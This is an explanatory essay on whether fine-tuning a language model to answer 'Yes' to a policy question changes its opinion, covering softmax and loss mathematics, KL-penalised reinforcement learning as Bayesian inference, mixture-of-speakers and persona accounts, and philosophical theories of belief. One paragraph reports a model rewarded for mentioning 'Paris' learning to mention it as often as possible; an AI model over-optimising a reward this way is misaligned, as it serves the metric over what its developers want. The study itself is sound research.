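# Does fine-tuning a language model on a yes-or-no answer change its opinion?

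## How a model answers a yes-or-no question, and what fine-tuning alters

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers can adjust a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose, such as a list of questions with "Yes" or "No" answers. This training can reverse a model's answer to a question of policy or morals. Some people say the model then has a new opinion, while others say it gives its old responses in different proportions.

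In the invented example used throughout, a model is asked "Should private cars be banned from city centres?" It answers Yes with probability 0.2 and No with probability 0.8. A developer then fine-tunes it to answer Yes. The "untuned model" is the model just before the fine-tuning under discussion.

### From the question to the answer

The network processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how this works. The network turns each token of the question into a list of numbers, and each layer revises these lists to reflect how the tokens relate to one another. The last step produces one number, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

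Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides the result by the sum over the whole vocabulary. If "Yes" and "No" were the only tokens, with logits z_Yes and z_No, the formula would read

P(Yes) = exp(z_Yes) / (exp(z_Yes) + exp(z_No)).

A logit of 0 for "Yes" and 1.39 for "No" gives "Yes" a probability of 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, so adding the same amount to both logits has no effect. A real vocabulary has far more than two entries, and some probability always goes to other openings, such as "It" or "Perhaps". *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* calls the probability outside the answers an experimenter has declared in advance "unexpressed mass". The car example sets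 it to zero for simplicity.

To produce text, the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities. In a hundred runs of the car question, about twenty replies would begin with "Yes". The software then appends the token to the question and passes the longer sequence through the network to get probabilities for the next token, repeating this until the reply ends. Each token therefore depends on all the earlier ones, including those the model has just produced. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) writes the probability of a whole response as the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the response so far.

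Suppose that after "Yes", the next token is "because" with probability 0.3. A reply then begins "Yes because" with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The 0.2 depends only on the question, while the 0.3 depends on both the question and the word "Yes". If an experimenter types "Yes" into the reply and lets the model continue, the 0.3 stays the same, because the same sequence of tokens gives the same probabilities whoever wrote it. Training that raises the 0.2 may or may not change the 0.3.

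In practice, the first token of a response strongly influences the rest. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, limits its analysis of training to this token, citing earlier work that found it largely determined whether the rest of the response was safe.

### Why 0.2 is not a degree of belief

Keeling and Street argue that the probability of a token can't be read as the model's confidence in an answer, so P(Yes) = 0.2 would not mean that the model is 20 per cent confident that cars should be banned. They test this reading, and several repairs to it, on a factual question, whether David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. The probability of "Yes" cannot itself be the confidence, because "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" affirm the same thing and have their own probabilities. Adding up all the affirmative tokens is not enough, because some probability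 goes to irrelevant words, such as "triangle", and the totals for yes and no then sum to less than one. One could discard the irrelevant words and rescale the rest to sum to one, but "probably" and "unsure" express an attitude to the question without affirming or denying it. If "Yes" has probability 0.70 and "probably" has 0.12, nobody has a rule for combining the two into one degree of confidence.

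A model can also give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", even though the two questions mean the same thing. A person's confidence in the proposition should not depend on which wording is used.

The probability of Yes also depends on the temperature, a number set by the user that divides all logits before the softmax. At temperature 1, the model answers Yes to the car question with probability 0.2. With the same weights, that probability is about 0.06 at temperature 0.5 and about 0.33 at temperature 2. Keeling and Street think this problem can be solved by using a temperature of 1, a natural choice because models are usually trained at that value. They have no comparable solution for the problem of wording.

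Other philosophers are more hopeful about token probabilities. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) propose the Minimal Assent Connection, a principle that derives a model's strength of belief from its next-token probabilities alone. They intend it as a new account of credence for language models, and they hold that norms of coherence apply to some models and not to others. The link between token probability and strength of belief is therefore a philosophical proposal, and anyone who relies on it has to defend it. The car question adds a difficulty because, unlike the *Fight Club* question, it has no agreed answer. The 0.2 can safely be read only as how often this model, at this temperature, begins its reply to this wording with "Yes". Whether such an answer can express an opinion depends on what one requires of an opinion.

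### What training changes

A model's first and longest stage of training, which produces a base model, teaches it only to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Hofweber and colleagues stress that this training aims to match the model's probabilities to the distribution of tokens in that text. Text about cars in cities comes from planners, shopkeepers, cyclists and people who drive everywhere. Everything after this stage is post-training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes the usual sequence, which OpenAI introduced in 2022. Developers use examples to teach the model to follow instructions, train a separate reward model on human judgements of responses, and then use reinforcement learning to make highly rated responses more frequent. The untuned model in the running example could be a base model or a finished assistant.

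Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model by example. The developer supplies prompts, each with a target response, and training raises the probability of those responses. When the targets are choices without reasons, this is called answer-only training. For example, in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) took everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, one for each end of a cultural scale such as collectivism to individualism, and trained models to pick the action at one end. They measured which way a model leaned by comparing the probabilities of the two answer labels at the first token. Because the order of the options can sway the choice, they showed the options in both orders and averaged the results.

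SFT works by reducing a number called the loss. For one question with the target "Yes", the loss is

L = −log P(Yes | question),

with the natural logarithm. It is zero when "Yes" is certain and grows without limit as "Yes" becomes improbable. Training needs to know how the loss responds to a small change in each logit, and that response is the gradient. Substituting the softmax gives L = −z_Yes + log(exp(z_Yes) + exp(z_No)), and differentiating with respect to z_Yes gives P(Yes) − 1. For the logit of "No" the gradient is simply P(No). Training moves against the gradient, so the "Yes" logit goes up and the "No" logit goes down.

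| P(Yes) before the step | Loss | Gradient on the "Yes" logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.61 | −0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Ren aptly likens the gradient to a force, since it pushes harder the less likely the model is to give the target answer. If a developer trained the same model to say "No", which it already says four times in five, the gradient on the "No" logit would start at only −0.2.

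If training could shift the two logits directly, each by the full size of its gradient, the first step would take P(Yes) from 0.2 to about 0.55, the second to 0.75 and the third to 0.83. Each step raises P(Yes) by less than the one before. Dierking and colleagues note that, with no limit on what the network can represent, the loss is lowest when the target has probability one. Training therefore has no intermediate stopping point that would correspond to "on balance, yes". A model that ends at 0.99 rather than 0.8 may just have trained for longer, so the higher figure is not a sign of firmer conviction.

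For a longer target, the loss adds up one such term per token. Each term uses the earlier tokens from the developer's example, even if the model would have produced different ones. Training on the target "Yes, because exhaust fumes harm the people who live there" would therefore train the reason along with the verdict. When the target is only the answer, the loss has no term for reasons.

Many fine-tuning experiments use a low-rank adapter, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

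### One set of weights for every question

Training cannot change the logits for one question in isolation, although the three steps above assumed it could. The network computes the logits from its weights, and it uses the same weights to answer every other prompt. The same is true of an adapter, which stays in place whatever the user asks. To raise the logit for "Yes" on the car question, training has to alter weights that the network also uses to answer questions about parking fees, fuel tax and the boiling point of water.

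Ren calculates how a single small training step changes the model's log-probabilities on other prompts. To a first approximation, the change on another prompt is the product of the learning rate (the size of the step) and three terms. One is the gap between prediction and target on the training example, which is the gradient from the previous section. Another measures how similar the two prompts are for the network, meaning how much the same weights influence the logits of both. The third keeps the probabilities on the other prompt summing to one. The car question gives the same push of −0.8 in every case, and the similarity term determines how much of that push carries over to another prompt.

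Ren demonstrates this with handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, a small network gave more probability to the label "4" when shown a 9, which looks rather like a 4. Its prediction for a 0 hardly changed. For digits, the images that were similar for the network were roughly the ones that look similar to people.

Language models show a related pattern across different responses to the same prompt. Ren fine-tuned several models, none larger than 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts with preferred responses, and tracked the probability of responses that were not in the training data. Rephrasings of a trained response at first became more probable along with it, then less probable. Ren's explanation is that similarity to the trained response raises their probability, while that response's growing share of the total lowers the probability of everything else. In his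 account, the effect of similarity weakens once the trained response is nearly certain. Ungrammatical strings of words, which were too dissimilar to benefit from this effect, lost probability from the start. The models are small by present standards, though Ren reports consistent trends across the sizes he tried.

A developer can't predict from this mathematics how fine-tuning will change the other answers of the model in the car example. The network might process questions similarly when they share a subject, so that training on car bans also changes its answers about congestion charges. If the similarity depends on the form of the question instead, the model would become more likely to say "Yes" to any yes-or-no question. Both effects could occur together, or any effect might be too small to notice. The developer would need to run experiments to find out which of these happens.

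### The question

Suppose training succeeds and raises the probability that the model answers Yes to the car question from 0.2 to 0.99. The model's opinion about cars in cities may have changed, or training may only have made it more likely to give an answer it already gave sometimes.

Anyone who reports what a model "thinks" assumes, usually without saying so, that its yes-or-no answers reflect a broader opinion. If a newspaper puts a list of yes-or-no questions to a chatbot and reports that it favours banning cars, readers will expect the chatbot to give reasons for a ban if asked, and to lean the same way if a council uses it to draft a traffic plan. A company makes a similar promise when it retrains its model after complaints and announces that the model no longer holds some view. If retraining changed only the first token of the answer, the model may still express the old view when a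 user requests an essay. If retraining changed the opinion itself, it may also have changed the model's advice on many related subjects that nobody checked.

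## The argument that only the probabilities of existing continuations change

Someone who doubts that fine-tuning gives a model new opinions can argue that it only changes the probabilities of continuations the model could already produce. We might call this the reweighting claim. Before fine-tuning, the model in the car example could argue both for and against a ban. On this view, training it to answer Yes makes one of those arguments more common and adds nothing to the model.

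The claim that only the probabilities of existing continuations change can be read in three ways. On the weakest reading, it applies to every kind of training. On a stricter reading, only the verdict becomes more likely, while the reasons that go with each verdict stay the same. On another strict reading, the model is a mixture of speakers, and training shifts weight from some speakers to others. The two stricter readings lead to different predictions about the same experiments.

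### Any training changes a distribution

A softmax never outputs exactly zero. The untuned model therefore gives some probability to every possible string of tokens, including an essay for the ban, an essay against it and a page of gibberish. Write P_old(y) for the probability of a response y before training and P_new(y) for its probability afterwards. Then

P_new(y) = P_old(y) × w(y), where w(y) = P_new(y) / P_old(y).

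The weight w(y) exists for every response, whatever the training did. Even a randomly initialized network gives every string a positive probability, so by this standard a model that learns French has only reweighted strings that were already available. Likewise, a woman who comes to support car bans becomes more likely to say sentences she could already have said. The claim is true in this form, but we can't use it to determine whether an opinion changed.

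The claim becomes more interesting if the weights w(y) are simple. If a few lines of code can compute them, the old model contributed nearly everything, whereas it contributed very little if they have to encode the whole of French. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested simple weights on the skill that turns a base model into an assistant. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, a base model may continue with a request for a cake recipe. They wrote a program with three rules, which make the end of the reply more likely as the reply grows, apply a fixed adjustment to the probabilities of 15 words, and penalise any token already used. At each step, they multiplied the program's probabilities by those of Llama-2-7B, a base model, and rescaled the products to sum to one.

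A judge model then compared the replies with those of a copy of Llama-2-7B that had undergone ordinary instruction tuning. The base model won 2.4 per cent of the comparisons on its own and 24.4 per cent with the three rules, where 50 per cent would mean equal quality. Dropping any one rule cut the figure to 16.3 per cent or less. Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of the examples they print a really good answer.

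Hewitt and colleagues also trained the base model on about a thousand good responses with the instructions deleted. This training could not teach the model which response belongs to which instruction, yet the trained model won 43.3 per cent of comparisons. The base model could apparently already match responses to instructions. In 80.4 per cent of cases it gave the right response a higher probability than a good response to some other instruction, and the instruction-tuned model did so in 77.4 per cent. The researchers suggest that the base model gave all the good responses some probability, but too little for it ever to produce them. Llama-2 may have seen instruction data in its first stage of training, but they got much the same result with OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included any.

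This is good evidence that a simple reweighting can bring out a large change in behaviour. But it concerns a skill, and opinions may work differently. It also doesn't show that ordinary training works by simple reweighting. When Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama-2 only to write poems from titles, it became better at following instructions in general and won 22.9 per cent of comparisons. Training it only on chess games had no such benefit. Predicting effects like these from the reweighting claim requires specifying which probabilities stay fixed.

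### Only the answer becomes more likely

When a model gives its verdict first and its reasons afterwards, the probability of the whole reply splits into two factors:

P(answer, reasons | question) = P(answer | question) × P(reasons | question, answer).

Answer-only training acts directly on the first factor. The stricter form of the claim is that the second factor stays fixed, so the model still explains a Yes as it did before training.

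Suppose the untuned model mentions exhaust fumes in 70 per cent of its explanations for Yes and in 10 per cent of its explanations for No. Training raises P(Yes) from 0.2 to 0.95 without changing either percentage.

| Reply | Before | After | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, mentions fumes | 0.14 | 0.665 | 4.75 |
| Yes, other reasons | 0.06 | 0.285 | 4.75 |
| No, mentions fumes | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.0625 |
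| No, other reasons | 0.72 | 0.045 | 0.0625 |

Fumes appear in 22 per cent of replies before training and in 67 per cent afterwards because every Yes reply has become 4.75 times as likely, whatever its reasons. Someone comparing the two models' replies might well mistake this increase for evidence that training had taught the model to give more weight to air quality. To find out whether the explanations changed, an experimenter has to hold the answer fixed. This means typing "Yes" at the start of the reply for both models and comparing what follows, then doing the same with "No".

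The equation covers only replies that begin with the verdict. If the user asks the model to argue first and decide at the end, the model produces different strings, and a fixed second factor implies nothing about their probabilities.

Philosophers know this pattern as Jeffrey conditioning, after Richard Jeffrey, who proposed it as a rule for changing one's beliefs. Ordinary conditioning applies when a person learns something for certain. Jeffrey's rule applies when the evidence only makes it more or less probable. With an asterisk for the new probabilities, the rule for any claim A is

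P*(A) = P(A | Yes) × P*(Yes) + P(A | No) × P*(No).

Diaconis and Zabell (1982) state in *Updating Subjective Probability* that the rule applies only if the person judges that the probability of A given each answer, which is the second factor, is the same as before.

A shopkeeper thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the council will ban cars. She thinks her sales have a 70 per cent chance of falling if it does and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't, which makes the overall chance 22 per cent. She then hears a radio report, over bad reception, that seems to announce the ban. Her probability for the ban rises to 95 per cent, so her probability that sales will fall rises to 67 per cent. She has plainly changed her mind about both the ban and her sales, even though her conditional probabilities haven't changed.

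So even a proof that training changed only the answer's probability would not show that the model's opinion stayed the same, or that the model has opinions at all. The shopkeeper's numbers are degrees of belief, whereas the model's are frequencies of text, and Keeling and Street's objections to treating one as the other still apply.

Jeffrey's rule also makes the smallest change that achieves the new answer probability. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of P_new(y) / P_old(y) over the new model's replies. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Like the probability of a reply, it splits into two parts, one for the answers and one for the explanations given each answer. Moving P(Yes) from 0.2 to 0.95 makes the first part 1.34, whatever the explanations are. The second part is zero if the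 explanations stay the same. If training also raised the share of Yes explanations that mention fumes from 70 to 90 per cent, the second part would be about 0.11.

Dierking and colleagues prove a result of the same form. They ask how to make a model express each perspective in proportions that a developer has chosen, while staying as close as possible to the model that reward training would produce. The best solution changes how often each perspective appears but keeps the same mix of responses within each perspective. These theorems identify the closest distribution but do not establish whether training finds it.

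### A mixture of speakers

The remaining form of the claim starts from the fact that many different people wrote the model's training text. To predict such text well, a model has to infer what sort of person is writing, so one can picture it as a weighted mixture of speakers. Training on "Yes" is evidence about who is speaking and moves weight towards the speakers who would say Yes.

In a mixture of just two speakers, a cyclist has a weight of 0.1 and says Yes to car bans 90 per cent of the time, and a motorist has a weight of 0.9 and says Yes 10 per cent of the time. The mixture says Yes with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, close to the 0.2 of the running example. Half of the 0.18 comes from the cyclist, so by Bayes' rule one observed Yes raises the cyclist's weight to 0.5. A second Yes raises it to 0.9. Each Yes multiplies the odds that the speaker is the cyclist by nine, because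 the cyclist is nine times as likely as the motorist to say it.

The mixture also moves toward the cyclist's other opinions. If the cyclist supports congestion charges 80 per cent of the time and the motorist 20 per cent, the mixture's support rises from 26 to 50 to 74 per cent, although nobody trained the model on congestion charges.

Training can also change the explanations, contrary to the claim that only the answer changes. Suppose the cyclist mentions fumes in 90 per cent of explanations for Yes and the motorist in 50 per cent. Before training, the two speakers contribute equally to the Yes replies, so 70 per cent of those replies mention fumes. After two observations, nearly all the Yes replies come from the cyclist, so about 90 per cent mention fumes. The explanations for Yes stay the same only if both speakers explain a Yes in the same way.

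Jozdien (2022) gave an early, informal version of this view in *Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior*, a post on an AI safety research forum. Another forum writer, Janus, had noticed that a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 gave oddly evasive answers when asked whether bugs are real, while the original model didn't. Jozdien suggested that the fine-tuning data had acted as evidence about the world that the text came from. After further training on polite, noncommittal text, a model would predict text from a world in which people often write that way. Because the developers had given the new data a lot of weight, the range of worlds would also narrow. That would explain why the model returned to pleasantries when someone inserted "you are a murderer" into a wedding toast.

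Jozdien offered all this with moderate confidence and admitted that the frame might explain too much. I think that worry is justified because the predictions depend on which speakers one puts into the mixture. A Yes to the car question is equally good evidence for a committed cyclist and for someone who says Yes to everything, including a proposal to build more city-centre car parks. If the theorist can choose the speakers after seeing the results, the mixture can be made to fit almost any result.

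*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a more recent version of the argument, proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. A forum commentary, *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, stresses that, on this account, post-training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, and the conversation so far helps determine which one the user meets. Refining a character goes further than reweighting, since a refined character may say things that no character in the original mixture would have said.

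The two-speaker example shows why some refinement may be unavoidable. Even with all the weight on the cyclist, P(Yes) is only 0.9. If training raises it to 0.99, either the mixture contained a more extreme speaker or training has changed the cyclist. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a summary of the proposal, leaves open whether post-training also gives models goals separate from those of the characters they simulate. It also says that longer and more intensive post-training might make models less like personas, and that the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025.

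### The optimum under a KL penalty

The reweighting claim has its firmest mathematical support in reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The developer gives each response y a reward r(y), and training seeks the distribution that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the untuned model.

A large β means a weak penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the solution. It treats the probability of each response as a separate variable, differentiates the objective subject to the probabilities summing to one, and sets the result to zero. This gives log P_new(y) = log P_old(y) + β × r(y) + a constant, and therefore

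P_new(y) = P_old(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. (Many papers use β for the weight on the penalty, in which case the formula divides by it.)

Suppose a Yes earns one more unit of reward than a No, whatever reasons follow. The untuned model answers Yes with probability 0.2, so the odds on Yes are 0.25. With β = 3, the formula multiplies these odds by exp(3), about 20, which gives odds of about 5 and a P(Yes) of 0.83. P(Yes) would be 0.40 with β = 1 and 0.97 with β = 5. Only the product of β and the reward gap matters, so a small reward gap under a weak penalty can have the same effect as a large one under a strong penalty. Dierking and colleagues point out that the probability of the less rewarded perspective falls towards zero as β grows, however small the gap.

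Every Yes reply gets the same reward, so the formula multiplies the probabilities of "Yes, because of the fumes" and "Yes, because of the noise" by the same number. Their proportions therefore stay the same. This update is again Jeffrey conditioning. If the raters also prefer some reasons to others, the multipliers differ and the proportions change.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule. The untuned model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. They show that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the model and that posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that earlier work on control had already established the result. On this reading, fine-tuning resembles conditioning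 the untuned model on its text being approved. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise treats the reward as a way of conditioning a model that predicts text.

Although the formula is described as conditioning, it gives little support to the idea of a mixture of speakers, because it applies to each prompt separately. If the reward concerns only the car question, the optimal answer probabilities for a new question about congestion charges are exactly those of the untuned model. The cyclist's other opinions become more likely too only if the network generalises from one question to another, which the formula does not describe.

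Without the penalty, the argument fails even for the car question. Korbak and colleagues show that pure reward maximisation puts all the probability on the responses with the highest reward. If every Yes reply gets the same reward, a model that always gives the same reason gets as much reward as one that varies its reasons. The forum version of their paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, shows samples from a model rewarded for text containing the word "Paris". A single mention was enough for the full reward, but the model still learned to mention Paris as often as it could.

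Readers of the forum post disagreed about whether the penalty has any deeper justification. One commenter called staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack" and thought developers should reward what they actually want, including diversity if they want it. Another replied that developers may never be able to give reliable feedback on hard questions, so it is valuable if the trained model says something the original model would have said under some condition. The post's author thought the answer depended on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. In the car example, preserving the old explanations is a design choice in the objective that a developer may not want to make.

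*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty in place, the optimum gives every option a positive probability if the starting model did. In the car example with β = 10, P(No) would be about 0.0002, so a user could read a thousand replies without seeing a No.

### Why a real network can depart from the formula

The derivation allows each probability to change independently. In a network with shared weights, the change that raises the logit for "Yes" may also alter the reasons that follow. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that no setting of the weights may be able to produce the ideal distribution. Training can then reach, at most, the best distribution the network can produce, which might have different explanations.

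Supervised fine-tuning departs further from the formula. Korbak and colleagues note that it minimises a different divergence, the one from the training examples to the model. If the target is a bare "Yes" and there is no penalty for moving away from the original model, training doesn't correct the model's explanations when they change. They might stay the same because a particular training run changed the weights only a little, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

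Even training with a penalty may not come close to the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* says that training approaches the Bayesian result as it converges, and reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward is what pushes a model towards a few outcomes, so the penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning. Korbak and colleagues note that their account doesn't yet explain why average reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training on human feedback.

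A developer can measure how far a model departs from the formula. In the car example, changing only the probability of each answer gives a KL divergence of 1.34. If the divergence over whole replies to the car question is also 1.34, the explanations after each answer are the same as before. Any excess measures how much those explanations changed on average.

### What each version predicts

The weakest form of the claim is compatible with every possible result. The other two forms imply different results for several measurements that an experimenter could make after training a model to answer Yes to the car question.

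| Measurement | If only the answer moves | If weight shifts between speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in ordinary replies | Change in step with the answers, as from 22 to 67 per cent | Change, by an amount that depends on the speakers |
| Reasons after the experimenter types "Yes" | Stay the same | Move towards the reasons of the favoured speakers |
| Answers about congestion charges | Stay the same | Move towards the answers of the favoured speakers |
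| Replies when the prompt asks for a motorist's view | Stay the same | Stay the same at first, then fail as training continues |

The last row follows from treating the prompt as evidence too. Suppose a request for a motorist's view favours the motorist by 100 to 1. After two observed Yes answers, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the cyclist, and the request reverses them, giving the motorist a weight of about 0.92. After six, the odds are about 59,000 to 1, and the same request leaves the cyclist ahead by nearly 600 to 1. The motorist would still be in the mixture, but only a much stronger prompt would make him the more likely speaker. Dierking and colleagues found that models became harder to steer towards the opposing view as training went on, though a mixture of speakers is only one possible explanation.

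Real training steps don't correspond one for one to observed answers, so the mixture predicts the direction of these changes better than their size. For a fair test, the experimenter should describe the speakers before looking at the results, for example by prompting the untuned model to answer as a committed cyclist and recording its replies to many questions. If the mixture is right, and the cyclist is the speaker that training favoured, the fine-tuned model should give similar replies without the prompt. If it gives reasons that the untuned model almost never gives under any prompt, then shifting weight between existing speakers is not enough to explain what training did.

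## When an output counts as an opinion

A developer could know exactly how training changed a model's answers and explanations and still not know whether the model has a new opinion, because people disagree about what an opinion is. Philosophers have several accounts of belief and related attitudes, and a model trained to answer Yes to the car question would have to meet different conditions under each.

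### A pattern of behaviour

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means being disposed to act and feel in certain ways. People expect a supporter of car bans to vote for one, to object when the council plans a new car park, and to feel pleased when another city closes its centre to traffic. He calls such a cluster of expectations a dispositional stereotype. Someone who fits it well enough holds the attitude, whatever is happening in her brain. In *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes* (2013), he extends the account to attitudes in general, including trusting a person and hating jazz, so it covers opinions about policy as well as beliefs about facts.

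Answer-only training directly changes only the model's tendency to begin its reply to one question with "Yes". To fit the stereotype, the model would also have to favour the ban when it explains its answer, drafts a traffic plan or comments on a proposed car park.

The fit can be partial. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes a person who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but often acts as if they were not. Schwitzgebel calls such cases "in-between" and thinks it's wrong to say either that the person has the belief or that they lack it. A model that answers Yes to the car question and then fills its traffic plans with parking spaces would be a similar case. Schwitzgebel recommends the dispositional account partly because it allows for such cases, but Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*,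 reject it.

Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include conscious experiences, and nobody knows whether a language model has any. Anyone who thinks an opinion requires such experiences can deny, without running an experiment, that the model has one. However, according to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), there is no necessary connection between belief and consciousness on most theories of belief.

Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed a related view, on which an entity has a belief if observers can properly interpret it as having one. In *Superficialism About Belief*, Schwitzgebel illustrates how little an entity's internal makeup matters on this view. If a block of balsa wood always behaved exactly like a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous, it would find them hideous too. For Dennett, the main test of an interpretation is whether it predicts behaviour.

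Suppose one observer thinks the fine-tuned model supports car bans, and another thinks it says Yes to any yes-or-no question. Both predict a Yes to the training question. If the model is asked "Should private cars be allowed in city centres?", the first observer predicts No and the second predicts Yes. If it is asked to divide a street between buses and parking, only the first observer has a basis for predicting the answer. On the interpretive view, the model has the opinion if the first observer's predictions keep succeeding where simpler ones fail.

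*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of this kind and concludes that attributing beliefs to language models can be a useful way to predict what they do. The paper concedes that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that the models believe anything. One reason for doubt is that prediction alone may be too easy a test of belief. *AI Wellbeing* notes that some versions of the interpretive view would attribute beliefs to thermometers. Other versions avoid this by adding conditions on what counts as a believer.

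### A state inside the network

Many philosophers think that a belief is a state inside the believer that causes behaviour. The blog post *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016) objects that aliens who acted and felt exactly like humans would surely share human beliefs, even if their brains worked differently. This objection has less force for language models, because people disagree about whether the models act like believers in enough situations.

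Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a practical reason to examine a model's internals when deciding what it believes. To learn which of two events a person thinks more likely, an experimenter can offer her a dollar if one of them happens and let her choose which. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not want it, but researchers can read and change every number in the network. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal marker that distinguishes sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false and that helps determine what it writes.

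Researchers usually look for such a marker with a probe, a small separate program that they train to read a property from the network's internal numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for what the probe finds, and a marker can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Herrmann and Levinstein use "accuracy" for the requirement that the marker be right about things the model should know. A marker can easily meet this requirement by accident. In earlier work, they examined probes that other researchers had trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". On one set of common facts, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", the figure fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had evidently picked up something that coincided with truth only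 in sentences without a "not".

"Coherence" requires the marker to treat a sentence, its negation and its paraphrases consistently. Researchers can check this without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent marker can't classify both "even" and "odd" as true. Coherence alone doesn't show that a marker tracks the model's own opinion, because a marker for what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent.

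"Uniformity" means that the marker is the same across different subjects, so a probe trained on cities also works on plants. "Use" means that the network relies on the marker. If researchers alter the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" to resemble that of a falsehood, a model that relies on the marker should give worse advice about what to take out in the rain.

The car question has no agreed answer, so researchers can't use it to test accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" from their tests for the same reason. A researcher would have to validate a probe on settled facts and then assume uniformity, meaning that the probe also works on the car question. That is a large assumption, since a network may represent "cars should be banned" differently from "Paris is in France".

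If the probe still worked after training, the representational account would count the new Yes as an opinion only if the probe's reading on the ban had changed too, and if altering the internal state changed the model's answers. If training changed only the last steps, which convert internal states into words, the model would say Yes while its internal state still favoured No. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require a model's beliefs to stay the same when its weights change, so on their account the new Yes can still count despite the earlier No.

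### The opinion of a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that it makes little sense to speak literally of what a dialogue system believes. The system plays a character, and the character may have opinions the way Hamlet does. The paper denies that the base model has a "true authentic voice" behind its characters.

Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model to a player in a game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object before answering questions, but the model may never choose one and instead just give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that the model likewise keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than settling on one.

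A developer could run this test on the car model by generating many separate replies to the same question. Suppose nearly all the replies are Yes, but one seems to come from a cyclist, another from a shopkeeper hoping for more customers and another from someone who likes to agree. The answer is then stable, but the character giving it varies. On the role-play view, training would have to make one supporter of the ban appear reliably before the answer could count as a character's opinion, and even then the opinion would belong to the character rather than the model.

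Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, and later training may make the character more stable. They also admit that the difference between taking an action and playing a character who takes it seems "a little moot" once the system can send emails or use other tools. If a council adopts a model's plan to close streets to traffic, the streets close even if the model drafted the plan in character.

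### Contradictory answers

A sceptic can object that a model's answers are too easy to reverse to count as opinions. If the user adds "You run a car dealership", the model that supported the ban may oppose it. The sceptic argues that people with real opinions don't give them up because someone added a sentence to the question.

The sceptic also objects that the model can contradict itself. The softmax makes Yes and No compete for probability within a single question, but no such rule connects different questions. The model in the running example might answer Yes to "Should private cars be banned from city centres?" with probability 0.99 and Yes to "Should private cars be allowed in city centres?" with probability 0.9. The loss for training on the ban question doesn't penalise this contradiction. If the training has taught the model to say Yes more often in general, the contradiction will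 get worse.

Defenders of the word "opinion" usually reply that people are inconsistent too. Survey researchers have long known that the wording of a question can change people's answers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on incoherent human judgement, and conclude that beliefs need only be coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful.

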